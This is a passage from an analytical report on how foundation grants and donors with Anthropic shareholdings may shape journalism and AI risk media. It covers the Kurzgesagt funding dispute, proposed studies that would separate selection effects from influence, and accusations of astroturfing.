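Foundations usually gave grants for a theme, such as global health. This suited both sides, because editors could say they had wanted to cover the subject anyway, and foundations could say they left the choice of stories to the editors. But Scott and colleagues found that the themes followed the foundations' priorities. Human trafficking, land rights and global health attracted the most support, while human rights, humanitarian aid and press freedom attracted less. Outlets also had an incentive to report other events from the angle of the funded theme. For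 example, a reporter with a health grant who covers a flood may write about cholera instead of the dam that failed.

One foundation's representative said they kept quiet about their interests because otherwise everybody would propose the same thing. The Future of Life Institute and the Tarbell Center, by contrast, publish lists of subjects they want to fund. Publishing a list is fairer to applicants who don't know anyone at the funder, but it probably steers more people. If 200 creators plan a series around the institute's priorities and 20 get the money, some of the other 180 may make theirs anyway.

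Funders sometimes go further and offer to pay for a particular investigation or series. In the survey by Preston and colleagues, 36 per cent of nonprofit newsrooms had received such an offer and 69 per cent of those had accepted, or about a quarter of all nonprofit newsrooms. Most said that the project was already on their list or that it had struck them as worthwhile. A newsroom that had already planned the project might have done it without the grant, if only later, but one that first thought of it when the money was offered has let a funder choose the topic, even if the choice was a good one.

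Grants can also change how reporters work. For *The New Advertisers* (2019), Ferrucci and Nelson interviewed 37 journalists at 30 US nonprofit newsrooms between 2015 and 2018, and then seven employees of five foundations. The journalists described grants that required virtual reality, software for consulting the audience, or trips to conferences to talk about the grant. One reporter had used audience software on stories where it seemed unnecessary, and said that if someone was paying the newsroom to do something, "we did it no matter what".

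Ferrucci and Nelson compare these foundations with the advertisers who used to pay for most news. Newspapers separated reporters from advertisers, but no similar separation had developed between reporters and foundations, partly because grants were often meant to change journalism. The study measures only what journalists perceived, and some of them may simply have disliked the extra work. It also predates Tarbell, whose rules separating donors from newsrooms are closer to the old separation from advertisers than to the arrangements these journalists described.

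### The argument over the Gates Foundation

According to Scott and colleagues, the Gates Foundation is by far the most active philanthropic supporter of nonprofit international journalism. It also spends heavily on global health, so critics worry that it is paying for coverage of problems it is trying to solve, by reporters who would be reluctant to examine its solutions. Scott's Nieman Reports essay *What's Wrong with Philanthro-Journalism?* describes similar concerns about the Omidyar Network and the Open Society Foundations.

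Rodney Benson, a professor at New York University, has warned that outlets that depend on project grants may be "captured by foundation agendas". He thinks the grants mainly divert attention from deep structural problems, without making coverage openly partisan. For instance, a reporter with a grant to cover malaria could write excellent articles about mosquito nets but have no time to ask whether one family's foundation should have so much influence over health policy.

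The foundations reply that they work hard to protect the independence of the journalists they fund, and the interviews mostly support this claim for individual stories. But the Gates Foundation has been open about wanting more than good reporting. Its head of global media partnerships wrote in 2017 that the media should "help in delivering social change". Many journalists would call that advocacy, though others would be glad to see their work lead to a vaccination campaign.

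To test Benson's claim, a researcher would have to compare large numbers of funded and unfunded articles, which nobody had done comprehensively when Scott and colleagues wrote. Lincoln (2025) reviewed the literature on journalism philanthropy several years later and still found little scholarly research, despite the large increase in funding. The critics may be right about what Gates-funded coverage leaves out, but interviews with grant recipients can't establish that.

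### Fear of losing the grant

Self-censorship is harder to detect than an instruction because it may leave no trace. An editor who expects to ask a foundation for more funding can pick the safer of two stories without mentioning the foundation to anyone, or even thinking of it. Scott and colleagues cite Ntibinyane's study of nonprofit investigative outlets in Africa, where journalists worried that funders who disliked their approach would not renew their grants. Ntibinyane called this "passive editorial interference".

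About three-quarters of the newsrooms in the 2023 survey said that their funders' interests were never a consideration in decisions about coverage. The rest didn't say "never", and people tend to under-report this kind of influence. Foundation employees told Ferrucci and Nelson they worried that grantees were less willing to report failures than successes, because grantees thought that admitting to a failed experiment would hurt their chances of more money. Outlets with that fear may also hesitate to publish articles that their funders would hate.

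Having several funders reduces an outlet's fear of offending any one of them, since no single funder can close it. But dealing with them all takes time. The Gates Foundation's officer admitted that reporting to four donors, each with its own strategy and deadlines, was normally "a painful process". Some donors also dislike grantees' efforts to find other money. In his review of the Tarbell Center for Manifund, Marcus Abramovitch wrote that he was "not a fan of trying very hard for non-OP dollars", meaning money from anyone but Open Philanthropy. He thought the community would be worse off if every group did this. That may be true of the time spent on fundraising, but an outlet with one funder has more to fear from offending it.

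### Outlets that would otherwise close

Very few of the international outlets that Scott and colleagues studied would have survived without foundation money. Keeping outlets open may be the largest effect of grants, and it is usually welcome, because foundation-funded reports on distant wars would often not exist otherwise. But it also means that funders help decide which outlets survive.

Two organisations closed around the time of the interviews. The editor of Humanosphere, which shut in June 2017, blamed the closure partly on being a journalist and so "temperamentally unsuited" to sales. The International Reporting Project closed in February 2018. Its deputy director said that attracting funders would have required expensive flights, events and a new website, and that the staff had wanted to spend their money on reporting. The people most willing to court foundations were therefore more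 likely to stay in the field, which could change journalism considerably even if no individual journalist changed.

AI risk media face the same kind of selection. An animation studio that gets grants can keep making films about extinction for years, while an equally talented studio with a sceptical script has to find a sponsor or enough viewers to pay for it. Relying on commercial income also has a selection effect, as Drew Spartz found when his struggling video recovered under a more frightening title.

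### The Kurzgesagt dispute

In December 2022 the YouTuber thehatedone released a video accusing Kurzgesagt of making propaganda for its "billionaire sponsors". The YouTuber estimated that Kurzgesagt had received $7 million from billionaires' funds, twice as much as it had ever received from Patreon supporters. Many of the sources listed with the video concern the Gates Foundation's record, how to measure global poverty, and whether carbon capture distracts from cutting emissions, and AI was not the video's main subject.

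The $7 million figure is about right. Open Philanthropy's first two contracts and a $570,000 grant from the Gates Foundation in 2015 add up to $6.2 million. But the comparison with Patreon is misleading because it leaves out Kurzgesagt's largest source of income, a shop that sells posters, toys and other merchandise.

Kurzgesagt answered in January 2023 that viewers had provided 65 per cent of its income between 2020 and 2022, through its shop, Patreon and advertising on its videos, and that sponsorships and grants had made up 24 per cent. Later that year, its video *How We Make Money on YouTube with 20M Subs* broke down its revenue over eight years. The shop had brought in 40 per cent, YouTube's advertisements 13 per cent, Patreon 9 per cent, Open Philanthropy 5 per cent, Gates organisations 3 per cent and other institutions 2 per cent.

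An eight-year average understates the share of a recent funder. Open Philanthropy's first contract dates from December 2021, so nearly all of its 5 per cent must have arrived within about a year of the video. If Kurzgesagt's revenue had been the same every year, that would be 40 per cent of one year's income. Revenue probably grew, so the true share was lower, but for a time Open Philanthropy was likely a much more important customer than the average suggests. Kurzgesagt could still have survived without it. Its shop now pays for around 60 per cent of the work on the YouTube channel.

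Kurzgesagt replied that its contracts bar every sponsor from influencing the details or conclusions of a video, though a sponsor may suggest a topic area such as global health or climate change. It added that it had often proposed the topics of the Gates videos. Open Philanthropy likewise describes the first contract as specifying a range of topics but no conclusions.

Both sides' evidence therefore points to the same kind of influence, in which donors paid for subjects they cared about and chose a studio whose outlook they liked. Kurzgesagt invites sponsorship from "like-minded people". Nobody has produced an email or a draft in which a donor dictated a line, which is what most people would expect from the word "propaganda". A hopeful video about climate technology might please Bill Gates because his funding shaped it, or he might have funded it because the studio was already hopeful.

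A researcher could investigate this by comparing sponsored and unsponsored Kurzgesagt videos on the same subject, and videos from before and after each donor arrived. The channel began in 2013, so it had only about two years of videos before the Gates grant in 2015. It had eight years of videos before Open Philanthropy's funding, enough to check whether the studio's interest in humanity's distant future grew after December 2021 or was already growing.

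### Funded work that criticises funders

Tani found that some Tarbell fellows' work had been critical of Anthropic, a company to which he says Open Philanthropy has ties. This counts against the idea that the fellows censor themselves to protect their donors' allies, but less than it seems to, because many people who worry about AI also think Anthropic is making the AI race worse. A donor who holds that view might welcome an article attacking the company.

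A critical investigation of Coefficient Giving by someone it pays would be a much harder test. Tani mentions a series of critical stories about the grantmaker in Politico, which he doesn't list among the newsrooms that have taken Tarbell fellows. One reported in 2023 that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a group the grantmaker had "effectively created", was funding fellows who worked on AI in Democratic senators' offices. This doesn't show that the host newsrooms avoided the subject, since they may never have had the story or their other reporters may have been busy. Semafor, which briefly hosted a fellow, published Tani's criticism of the arrangement, but only after it had ended the placement.

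What an outlet publishes about its owner's business is just as hard to interpret. The Pulitzer Center's *The Complicated Relationship Between Journalism Funding and Tech* (2026) cites reporting that *The Washington Post* published unsigned editorials, podcasts and guest columns in favour of building more data centres. Often the paper didn't clearly disclose that its owner, Jeff Bezos, is the largest shareholder in Amazon, which runs many of them. Bezos might have asked for these pieces, hired opinion editors who agreed with him, or employed people who guessed what he would like. Readers can't tell which from the articles. Bezos also has more power over the paper than a foundation has over an outlet it funds, because an owner can replace the editor.

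### Why funded and unfunded outlets would differ anyway

Creators with grants could warn about an AI catastrophe far more often than creators without them even if the money had changed nobody's mind. A count of articles that found this difference would therefore not be enough to show that grants had changed what creators said.

In a hypothetical group of 100 creators who cover AI, each makes ten videos a year. Thirty think AI could cause a catastrophe and say so in every video. The other 70 don't think so and never say it. Without grants, they make 1,000 videos a year, and 300 of them warn of catastrophe.

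In a hypothetical case, a foundation funds 20 of 100 creators. It looks for people who share its view of the danger from AI, so 18 of the 20 already believe in that danger. Each grant pays for an assistant, which doubles the creator's output from 10 videos to 20. All 100 creators keep the opinions they had before.

| | Videos | Videos that warn of catastrophe | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All creators, without grants | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
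| The 20 funded creators | 400 | 360 | 90% |
| The 80 unfunded creators | 800 | 120 | 15% |
| All creators, with grants | 1,200 | 480 | 40% |

The funded creators are six times as likely to warn of catastrophe as the unfunded ones. None of that gap comes from pressure, because the same 20 people warned of it in 90 per cent of their videos before they received grants. A firewall between the foundation and the creators would not have changed any of the figures in the table.

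Yet the public now hears the warning in 40 per cent of videos instead of 30. If five of the funded believers would have stopped making videos without a grant, there would have been only 95 creators and 250 warnings, or 26 per cent, so the grants raised the share by 14 percentage points rather than 10.

Suppose instead that nobody would have given up, but that the grants also corrupt the two funded sceptics, who start warning of catastrophe to please the foundation. The total rises to 520 warnings out of 1,200, or 43 per cent. Selection added ten points and corruption added three. In this example, people who argue only about whether funders pressure their grantees would miss the larger part of the effect.

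The real proportions are unknown and depend heavily on how one-sided the funder's choices are. If the foundation had picked six believers and 14 sceptics, in proportion to the whole group, the share of warnings would have stayed at 30 per cent even though the number of videos rose. A funder who chose grantees by Abramovitch's alignment score would be close to the 18-and-two case by design.

Donors might reply that this is what they are paying for. They think the danger gets too little attention, and anyone who funds a cancer charity or a free-market magazine is also trying to make one message more common. That is a fair defence of their motives, but a viewer who notices more channels expressing worry about AI might conclude that more people have examined the evidence and become worried, when in this example the number of worried people hasn't changed.

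### A study that could separate the effects

Following the same creators over time removes much of the selection problem. A researcher could collect each creator's work from the two years before a grant and the two years after it. Readers who didn't know the author, date or funder would then score every piece for its subject, its accuracy, the range of people it quoted, and whether it treated catastrophe as a serious possibility. At least two readers should score each piece so the researcher can check whether they agree.

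Comparing what grantees said over time is not enough, because opinion about AI has shifted for everyone. For example, the collapse of FTX in November 2022 cut off some grantees for reasons unrelated to their work, which would normally make a good natural experiment. But OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month, which is an obvious alternative explanation for any change in what those grantees said about AI.

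The study therefore also needs applicants who narrowly missed the same grant. Suppose successful applicants treated catastrophe as a serious possibility in 40 per cent of their articles before the grant and 60 per cent afterwards, while narrowly rejected applicants went from 40 to 55 per cent. Researchers comparing the two groups would attribute 15 points of the grantees' 20-point rise to events that affected everybody, and 5 to the grant. Someone who looked only at the grantees would attribute all 20 to the grant.

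The number of people is the main practical obstacle. Tarbell planned 20 fellowships for 2026, and perhaps ten of those would go to applicants close to the dividing line. Assume that reporters differ a lot from one another, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points in the share of their articles that take catastrophe seriously. For two groups of *n* reporters, the standard error of the difference is then

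25 × √(2/*n*) percentage points,

and a study has about four chances in five of detecting a difference 2.8 times that size. With ten reporters in each group, it could reliably detect only a difference of 31 points or more. With 100 in each group, it could detect 10 points. A null result from a single year's fellows would therefore mean very little.

A lottery would provide larger and more comparable groups. Each year, Tarbell could identify 40 applicants it would be happy to support and choose 20 at random, which would give 100 in each group after five years. This may be little less careful than the usual selection, because assessors are often close to guessing when they have to separate the 20th-best applicant from the 21st.

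Some rejected applicants would leave journalism and write nothing, so the researcher would have no articles of theirs to score. The study should still include them, because keeping people in journalism is part of a grant's effect. The researcher should report how many articles each group published as well as what the articles said. Beginners also have little earlier work to compare, so the before-and-after method is better suited to senior fellows and established video channels.

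The lottery would measure the effect of a whole fellowship, including the training, the contacts and the host newsroom. A funder could isolate the effect of the fear of losing money by randomly assigning grant lengths. Half of the outlets would get one year with a chance of renewal, and the other half three guaranteed years. If the outlets on one-year grants covered the funder's allies more gently, the most likely reason would be concern about renewal.

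Stories about funders are rare, so even that experiment might produce too few of them. A cheaper test would ask reporters and editors to rate a set of story ideas. One might be about a nonprofit that exaggerated its results, with its main donor randomly named as either Coefficient Giving or a foundation with no connection to the newsroom. If people at outlets funded by Coefficient Giving rated the story lower when it named Coefficient Giving, and people at unfunded outlets didn't, that would be good evidence of self-censorship. Some participants would guess the purpose and adjust their answers, so the researcher should hide the idea among a dozen others.

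None of these experiments would show how far a funder favours people who already agree with it. To measure that, a researcher would need the applications, including the rejected ones, and a record of what each applicant had published beforehand. Only the funders have those files. Coefficient Giving or Tarbell could let an outside researcher read them in confidence and agree in advance that the results would be published whatever they were.

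## Donors who hold shares in AI companies

Some donors who pay for warnings about AI also own part of Anthropic, a company that presents itself as more careful about the dangers than its rivals. Crozier (2026) raised concerns about these ties in September 2026 in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. The conflict became more prominent in November, when Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq and anyone could look up their price.

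### What the donors own

Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested. Coacci (2025) reported in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had since moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle that would reinvest the returns. The couple can't spend those returns on themselves, but they could fund more grants to causes they support.

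Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic, posted what he called an audit of the company's finances. He puts the stake at more than $7.7 billion, which would be a fifteenfold rise in about 16 months. He says that Good Ventures holds the shares and that they make up most of its portfolio. The $7.7 billion figure is unverified, but Good Ventures' tax returns should eventually show whether it is right, because private foundations have to report their investments.

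Coefficient Giving's statements indicate rising wealth but do not name a company as the source. In December 2025 it said Good Ventures' available assets had grown by roughly 50 per cent since the end of 2023. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced an increase in that year's commitment to the charities GiveWell recommends, from $175 million to $1 billion. It described the increase as a one-off surge, driven mainly by growing expectations of future funds, much of which depended on the value of very volatile assets.

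There is no reliable public figure for Tallinn's current stake. On an online forum, he has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety.

Omidyar Network, which runs a residency for reporters, bought its Anthropic shares much later. Omidyar Network (2024) said it bought just under 50,000 shares from the bankrupt exchange FTX. It paid $1.5 million, or about $30 a share, according to ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*. The Ford Foundation invested $5 million and the Nathan Cummings Foundation $1 million. The three together bought less than 1 per cent of the shares FTX was selling.

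The financial website ZeroHedge valued Omidyar's stake at more than $55 million when trading opened, according to a summary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Anthropic投资人被曝资助《纽约时报》专栏作者，关联媒体曾要求黄仁勋辞职* (2026). At the opening price of $111.50, 50,000 shares would be worth only $5.6 million, about a tenth of that. The share count and the valuation could both be right if Anthropic split each share into ten before listing and Omidyar has sold none.

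### What the share sale changed

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its IPO by selling shares at $83 each, and they closed at $97.17 on the first day (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*). Until then, early investors could sell only privately. Donors can sell more easily on a public market, so keeping their shares becomes more clearly a choice once any temporary restrictions end.

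The sale also created many more potential donors with the same conflict. Anthropic's employees held options and other equity worth close to $250 billion at the $83 price. One per cent of that would pay for AI risk communication for about 150 years at the middle estimate for 2026. But many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026).

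| Holder | Published figure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna | $500 million; Bass estimates $7.7 billion | Moved to a nonprofit vehicle |
| Tallinn | No reliable current figure | Says he spends proceeds on AI safety |
| Omidyar Network | Bought for $1.5 million; ZeroHedge estimates $55 million | Held as an investment |
| Anthropic's seven co-founders | $112 billion at the offer price | Pledged: 80 per cent of their shares |
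| Anthropic | 5 per cent of its shares | Planned for a new public benefit fund |

Some Anthropic employees may wait to sell their shares even when they can. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that many of them seem to think the market undervalues the company. It adds that organisations hoping for their money remember FTX, whose collapse forced some grantees to return donations.

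### Jasmine Sun and *The New York Times*

Jasmine Sun writes a newsletter about AI and the culture of Silicon Valley. In the first half of 2026 she received $50,000 as one of Omidyar Network's Reporters in Residence. Bankless' *AI Populism* (2026), a podcast episode from 13 May, introduces her as a contributing writer at *The Atlantic* with a recent opinion piece in *The New York Times*.

In August, Sun published an article about data centres with a grant from the Tarbell Center, and the article disclosed the grant. On 17 November the *Times* announced that she would join its opinion section to write a weekly newsletter on AI and contribute to editorials about technology.

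The next day, as Anthropic set its offer price, the *Times* published Sun's essay about what the company's employees believe. She had spent a year talking to them, and in the essay she asked whether Anthropic could keep to its safety mission after selling shares to the public. The essay didn't mention that she had received money from an Anthropic shareholder.

ZeroHedge reported the connection later that month. Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, replied that Tarbell had funded only the August article, not Sun's work for the *Times*. Omidyar said its residents had full editorial independence. ZeroHedge's article included no response from the *Times*.

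There is no evidence that Omidyar or any other investor interfered with the essay, and Sun did not hide the residency. On her newsletter's website, she thanks Omidyar's programme by name, along with other supporters, and says she works "without any external editorial oversight". Omidyar Network also has a public profile of her, *Jasmine Sun*. But *Times* readers were unlikely to look at either page, and her thank-you note doesn't mention that Omidyar owns Anthropic shares.

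Omidyar paid Sun and owns far less than 0.01 per cent of Anthropic, so Strom (2026) is wrong to call the money "Anthropic funding" in *NYTimes*, a post on the conservative site Hot Air. Omidyar's chief executive, Mike Kubzansky, told ImpactAlpha that the foundations were "under no illusions" about how much influence their shares would give them.

If Omidyar's stake was worth $55 million, one essay would have to add more than $1 billion to Anthropic's market value for the stake's gain to repay Sun's $50,000. A critic could still point out that this is a rise of 0.1 per cent in the share price. But Omidyar had agreed to fund Sun months before the *Times* hired her, so it could hardly have planned for an essay there on the eve of trading.

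Omidyar's reputation is a more plausible source of conflict than its profit. When it bought the shares, it publicly praised Anthropic's "commitment to transparency, accountability, and safety" and said it hoped investors like itself would help protect the company's mission. An essay concluding that the mission was empty would make Omidyar's judgement look poor. But all three foundations told ImpactAlpha they would sell if Anthropic failed to live up to its stated values, and they would need honest reporting to know whether it had.

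The *Times* should have disclosed the residency in the essay. Sun's year of interviews probably overlapped with the residency, and the essay was about a company her funder had invested in. One sentence would have been enough, like the one NBC included about the Future of Life Institute (FLI) for a much less direct connection.

### *Transformer* and Jensen Huang

On 9 November, ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading, the editor of the specialist newsletter *Transformer* called for Jensen Huang to resign as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Huang resigned three days later, and Nvidia's board reappointed him on 23 November. The timing alone doesn't show that the editor's call influenced Huang's decision.

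Critics objected that *Transformer* gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, whose main donors have a stake in Anthropic. Anthropic's leaders have long supported strict limits on chip exports to China, where Nvidia wants to sell chips. A weaker Nvidia lobby could therefore help Anthropic by making it harder for Chinese competitors to get chips.

But a crisis at Nvidia could also hurt Anthropic. Pollard lists Nvidia's turmoil among the reasons it is uncertain how much money AI companies' shareholders will have to give away. A funder seeking the best price for Anthropic shares would have had good reason not to alarm AI investors just before the sale. Nobody has produced evidence that Coefficient Giving suggested the editorial or saw it in advance, and the editor could have reached his opinion without considering Anthropic's share price.

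*Transformer* bans staff from owning shares in companies they cover, but its largest funder depends on donors whose holding is far larger than any reporter's would be. This makes the objection harder to dismiss. To understand it, readers would need to know about Moskovitz's investment as well as who funds the publication.

### Do warnings about AI make the shares more valuable?

Bass argues that Anthropic and the groups that warn about AI help each other grow, and that each would hurt itself by stopping. On this account, Anthropic's growth makes Good Ventures richer, which lets it pay for more warnings and more work on regulation. The warnings make Anthropic's models seem more powerful and lead to rules that suit the company, so it grows further.

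If AI shares keep rising in value, more money will probably be available for AI risk media. Coefficient Giving was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, and by early September it had already spent more than twice as much as in all of 2025. But half of that $2 billion was for GiveWell's global health recommendations, so much of the new wealth is paying for things like malaria prevention.

Bass's claim that the groups would be crippled or die without Anthropic is less convincing. Coacci reported that Moskovitz had about $10 billion personally and another $10 billion in the foundation. Losing a $7.7 billion stake would probably force painful cuts, but the couple could still support every video channel and newsroom they now fund.

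The argument also depends on warnings raising the value of the shares, which they could do in several ways. They could lead to regulation that protects large companies from small ones. If a law required every developer of advanced AI to spend $100 million a year on safety tests, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.2 per cent of it on the tests, while a start-up with $200 million in revenue would spend half. Frightening stories may also persuade customers that the technology is powerful, and worried customers may prefer the supplier that seems most careful.

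Other responses to the same warnings would reduce the shares' value. Anthropic's share price depends on investors expecting it to build and sell much more capable models, so a ban on superintelligence or a long pause in development could eliminate much of that value. Strict liability for accidents would be expensive for every AI company, and public anger about data centres could leave Anthropic short of computing power.

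The possible gains and losses on the shares are far larger than the cost of the media. If Bass's figure of $7.7 billion is right, a rise of about 0.2 per cent in Anthropic's share price would cover the middle estimate for all AI risk communication in 2026. A fall of 10 per cent would cost $770 million. A donor who cared only about the shares would therefore pay for warnings that lead to moderate regulation and avoid any that might lead to a halt.

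Tallinn's and Moskovitz's donations don't follow that pattern. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, funded mostly by Tallinn, supported the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders want to halt the development of superintelligence. Tallinn is also a director of FLI, which campaigns to prohibit it. Open Philanthropy has long funded 80,000 Hours, where Wiblin made his case for public pressure to stop the AI race. Such funding could still serve a donor's financial interests if demands for a halt are unlikely to succeed and make milder rules look reasonable, but by that reasoning almost any grant could count as evidence of a profit motive.

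Omidyar and Ford don't fit the theory well either. Both bought shares in Anthropic and fund the Pulitzer Center, whose AI fellowship programme accuses technology companies of promoting "extinction narratives".

The donors were also concerned about AI before they held shares in AI companies. Tallinn co-founded FLI in 2014, seven years before Anthropic's first funding round. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Semafor that the organisation became interested in AI safety about ten years ago, when people found the subject weird (Ben Smith, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, 2026). Moskovitz and Tuna were funding AI safety work before Anthropic existed, so their investment in the company can't explain why they began.

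Owning shares could still affect what donors do now. A donor with shares in Anthropic might sincerely fear AI and still be slower to fund an investigation of Anthropic than one of OpenAI, or might prefer experts who consider Anthropic the responsible company. This would be much harder to notice than a campaign of exaggerated warnings. Tani found that some Tarbell fellows have criticised Anthropic, but a few articles can't rule out a general tendency to treat the company more gently.

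Berger denies that Coefficient Giving represents Anthropic's interests. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he told Smith, adding that he didn't think the organisation had the same personal stakes in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI as others did. But Smith describes it as a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it to be one of two main channels for donations from the new AI fortunes. In that case, Coefficient Giving will have reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic's staff even if Good Ventures sells every share.

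Tallinn defends his AI investments by arguing that leading AI founders could raise money without him, and that his philanthropy is needed most if AI advances quickly. The second argument is a case for what investors call mission hedging, which means owning assets that gain value when the problem they want to solve gets worse. For example, a donor might put $100 million into AI shares that would be worth $500 million if AI advanced rapidly and $50 million if it stalled, and so have the most to give when the danger was greatest.

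A critic on the same forum replied that investing in a company can look like an endorsement and make it harder to criticise the company later. Donors could reduce that problem by selling their Anthropic shares and buying a broad fund of technology companies. They would keep some of the hedge and have much less reason to favour Anthropic over its rivals.

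## Testing the accusation of astroturfing

Since at least 2023, critics have accused a few wealthy donors of manufacturing the public's fear of AI. Astroturfing is the most serious version of the charge, because it alleges a hidden sponsor and faked popular support. Most of the critics' evidence is about grants, job placements and shared donors.

### How the accusation developed

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the *AI Panic* newsletter, added up public grant records for *2023*, a Techdirt review of that year's arguments about AI. She found that effective altruist funders, mainly Open Philanthropy, had given about half a billion dollars since 2014 for work on existential risk from AI. She concluded that a "well-oiled 'x-risk' machine" was behind the year's warnings and that the movement had taken over media coverage of AI.

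The grants are real, but by her own chronology, commercial newspapers played a large part in the panic. She traces the turning point to a *New York Times* story by Kevin Roose about his disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Other outlets then competed to publish more alarming headlines, which newspapers seeking readers might do without any grant.

In the Techdirt article *2024*, she raised the total to $1.6 billion and described a "top-down movement" rather than a grassroots one. Two items made up about 90 per cent of that total: $780 million in Open Philanthropy grants and $665 million for the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI probably got much less than $665 million for its Shiba Inu coins and hasn't spent all of the proceeds. The Open Philanthropy figure includes programmes on global catastrophic risks, some of which also deal with pandemics. Her total is therefore a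 poor guide to spending on persuasion.

The same article quotes Rational Animations describing a conversation with Open Philanthropy about giving viewers an easy way into an "intellectual rabbit hole". This is rare evidence of a funder and a video maker discussing what videos should achieve, though the quoted passage is about getting viewers to learn more, not what a script should conclude.

Weiss-Blatt also objects to "message testing", according to the newsletter Ben's Bites. Groups including the Existential Risk Observatory surveyed people to see which descriptions of the danger persuaded them, and found that "dangerous AI" worked better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats. Political campaigns routinely do this, so the surveys are good evidence that these groups are campaigning, but the groups could be testing how to express a fear they sincerely hold.

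Politico extended the argument to Congress in October 2023 with *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Senate offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow. Open Philanthropy and Horizon both said they didn't screen fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk. But Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". Open Philanthropy also said there that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

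The headline's claim that the network "took over Washington" goes further than this evidence. *Politico* showed that fellows were well placed to influence bills, but it didn't identify any clause that a fellow had written to suit a donor. Within days, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in *Fortune* that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence", although *Politico* had found many of the placements on Horizon's own website.

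A better example of secrecy in Politico's report involves RAND, a think tank that Open Philanthropy had just given $5.5 million for research on AI risks. A RAND researcher emailed out a proposal for licensing AI developers and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. He said he had shared the proposal with about 40 congressional staff. RAND said he made the request because the document wasn't final.

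The Washington Examiner published two investigations in November 2025. One of them, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, counted Horizon fellows in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices. It noted that Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted one, later introduced a bill on chip exports. His office didn't say whether the fellow had helped with it. The newspaper also reported that some fellows had published essays criticising heavy regulation and apocalyptic arguments about AI, which counts against the theory that Horizon places people to promote both.

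In the other investigation, the Washington Examiner reviewed articles by the Tarbell Center's 2025 fellows and concluded that donors were paying to "insert" reporters who amplified their concerns. AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. But the newspaper published no counts or comparison with other AI reporters, so readers can't tell whether the fellows covered these topics unusually often. Its examples also included cheating, deepfakes, bigoted chatbots and the energy use of data centres. Weiss-Blatt had complained that the same donors' AI safety money didn't go to near-term problems like these.

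Tani noticed that the Examiner's article on Tarbell "popped up" around the time he began asking people about the fellowship. An opponent of Tarbell may have suggested the story to the newspaper, but the timing alone doesn't show that.

By September 2026 the focus had moved from effective altruism to Anthropic. Kevin Bass wrote that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was "on Anthropic's payroll". He reasoned that METR's funders depend on Good Ventures, which owns Anthropic shares. That would be an indirect conflict of interest, but it wouldn't mean that Anthropic pays METR. Three days later, the Examiner published Crozier's investigation under a headline that put "independent" in quotation marks and attributed the groups' backing to Anthropic's allies. Some major donors own Anthropic shares, but that doesn't show that Anthropic directs the groups' work.

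Partisan writers have gone further. The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) describes a "reinforcing system" in which safety groups publicise alarming incidents, subsidised journalists cover them, and the resulting fear gives evaluators more power. All of this could happen without coordination. Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* calls FLI and the Center for AI Safety "front groups" that "launder donor intent". A front group conceals who controls it, but FLI names its directors, and the donor of its endowment has no role in its decisions.

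The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* makes a better argument. The title refers to the average amount Tarbell pays for each article it supports with a grant. The author concedes that no public memo shows Tarbell giving orders to reporters, but argues that an organisation doesn't need to edit anyone's copy if it chooses which reporters to pay. This argument is sound, although The Dossier has its own interest in the matter, since its publisher, Jordan Schachtel, advises the pro-industry group Innovation Council Action.

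### Four questions

"Astroturfing" combines several accusations that need different evidence. The table separates them into four questions and applies each to a reporter, a video maker and an influencer.

| Question | Tarbell fellow in a newsroom | Creator with an FLI grant | Influencer paid per click through Urban Legend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the funding hidden? | Sometimes, by the newsroom | FLI's terms forbid it | Usually |
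| Does the payer dictate the message? | No evidence of it | Topics yes, scripts unknown | Link yes, wording unknown |
| Is the speaker expressing views they don't hold? | No evidence of it | No evidence of it | Unknown |
| Is the scale of support faked? | No | No | Probably |

The term "astroturfing" fits best when someone both hides the sponsor and makes a campaign look like spontaneous support. A company that dictates every word of a labelled advertisement isn't astroturfing, and neither is a reporter who forgets to mention a grant. The more than 400 fake accounts that defended Nvidia met both conditions. Of the three cases in the table, only the influencer comes close.

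Whether the Tarbell fellow's funding counts as astroturfing is a close call because newsrooms disclose it unevenly. The Dossier's article opens by quoting a disclosure that a story "was supported by a grant from the Tarbell Center". It later claims that readers can't know a donor's foundation paid for the work, which is partly right because the disclosure names Tarbell but not Coefficient Giving. A newsroom that omits even this disclosure is hiding something its readers would want to know, but the reporter is still one named person doing a normal job.

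The hardest question about the creator with an FLI grant is who decides the message, because FLI's published terms don't make clear whether FLI can approve a script. If FLI can, the creator's video is closer to an advertisement than to independent work, though the channel and its audience would still be real.

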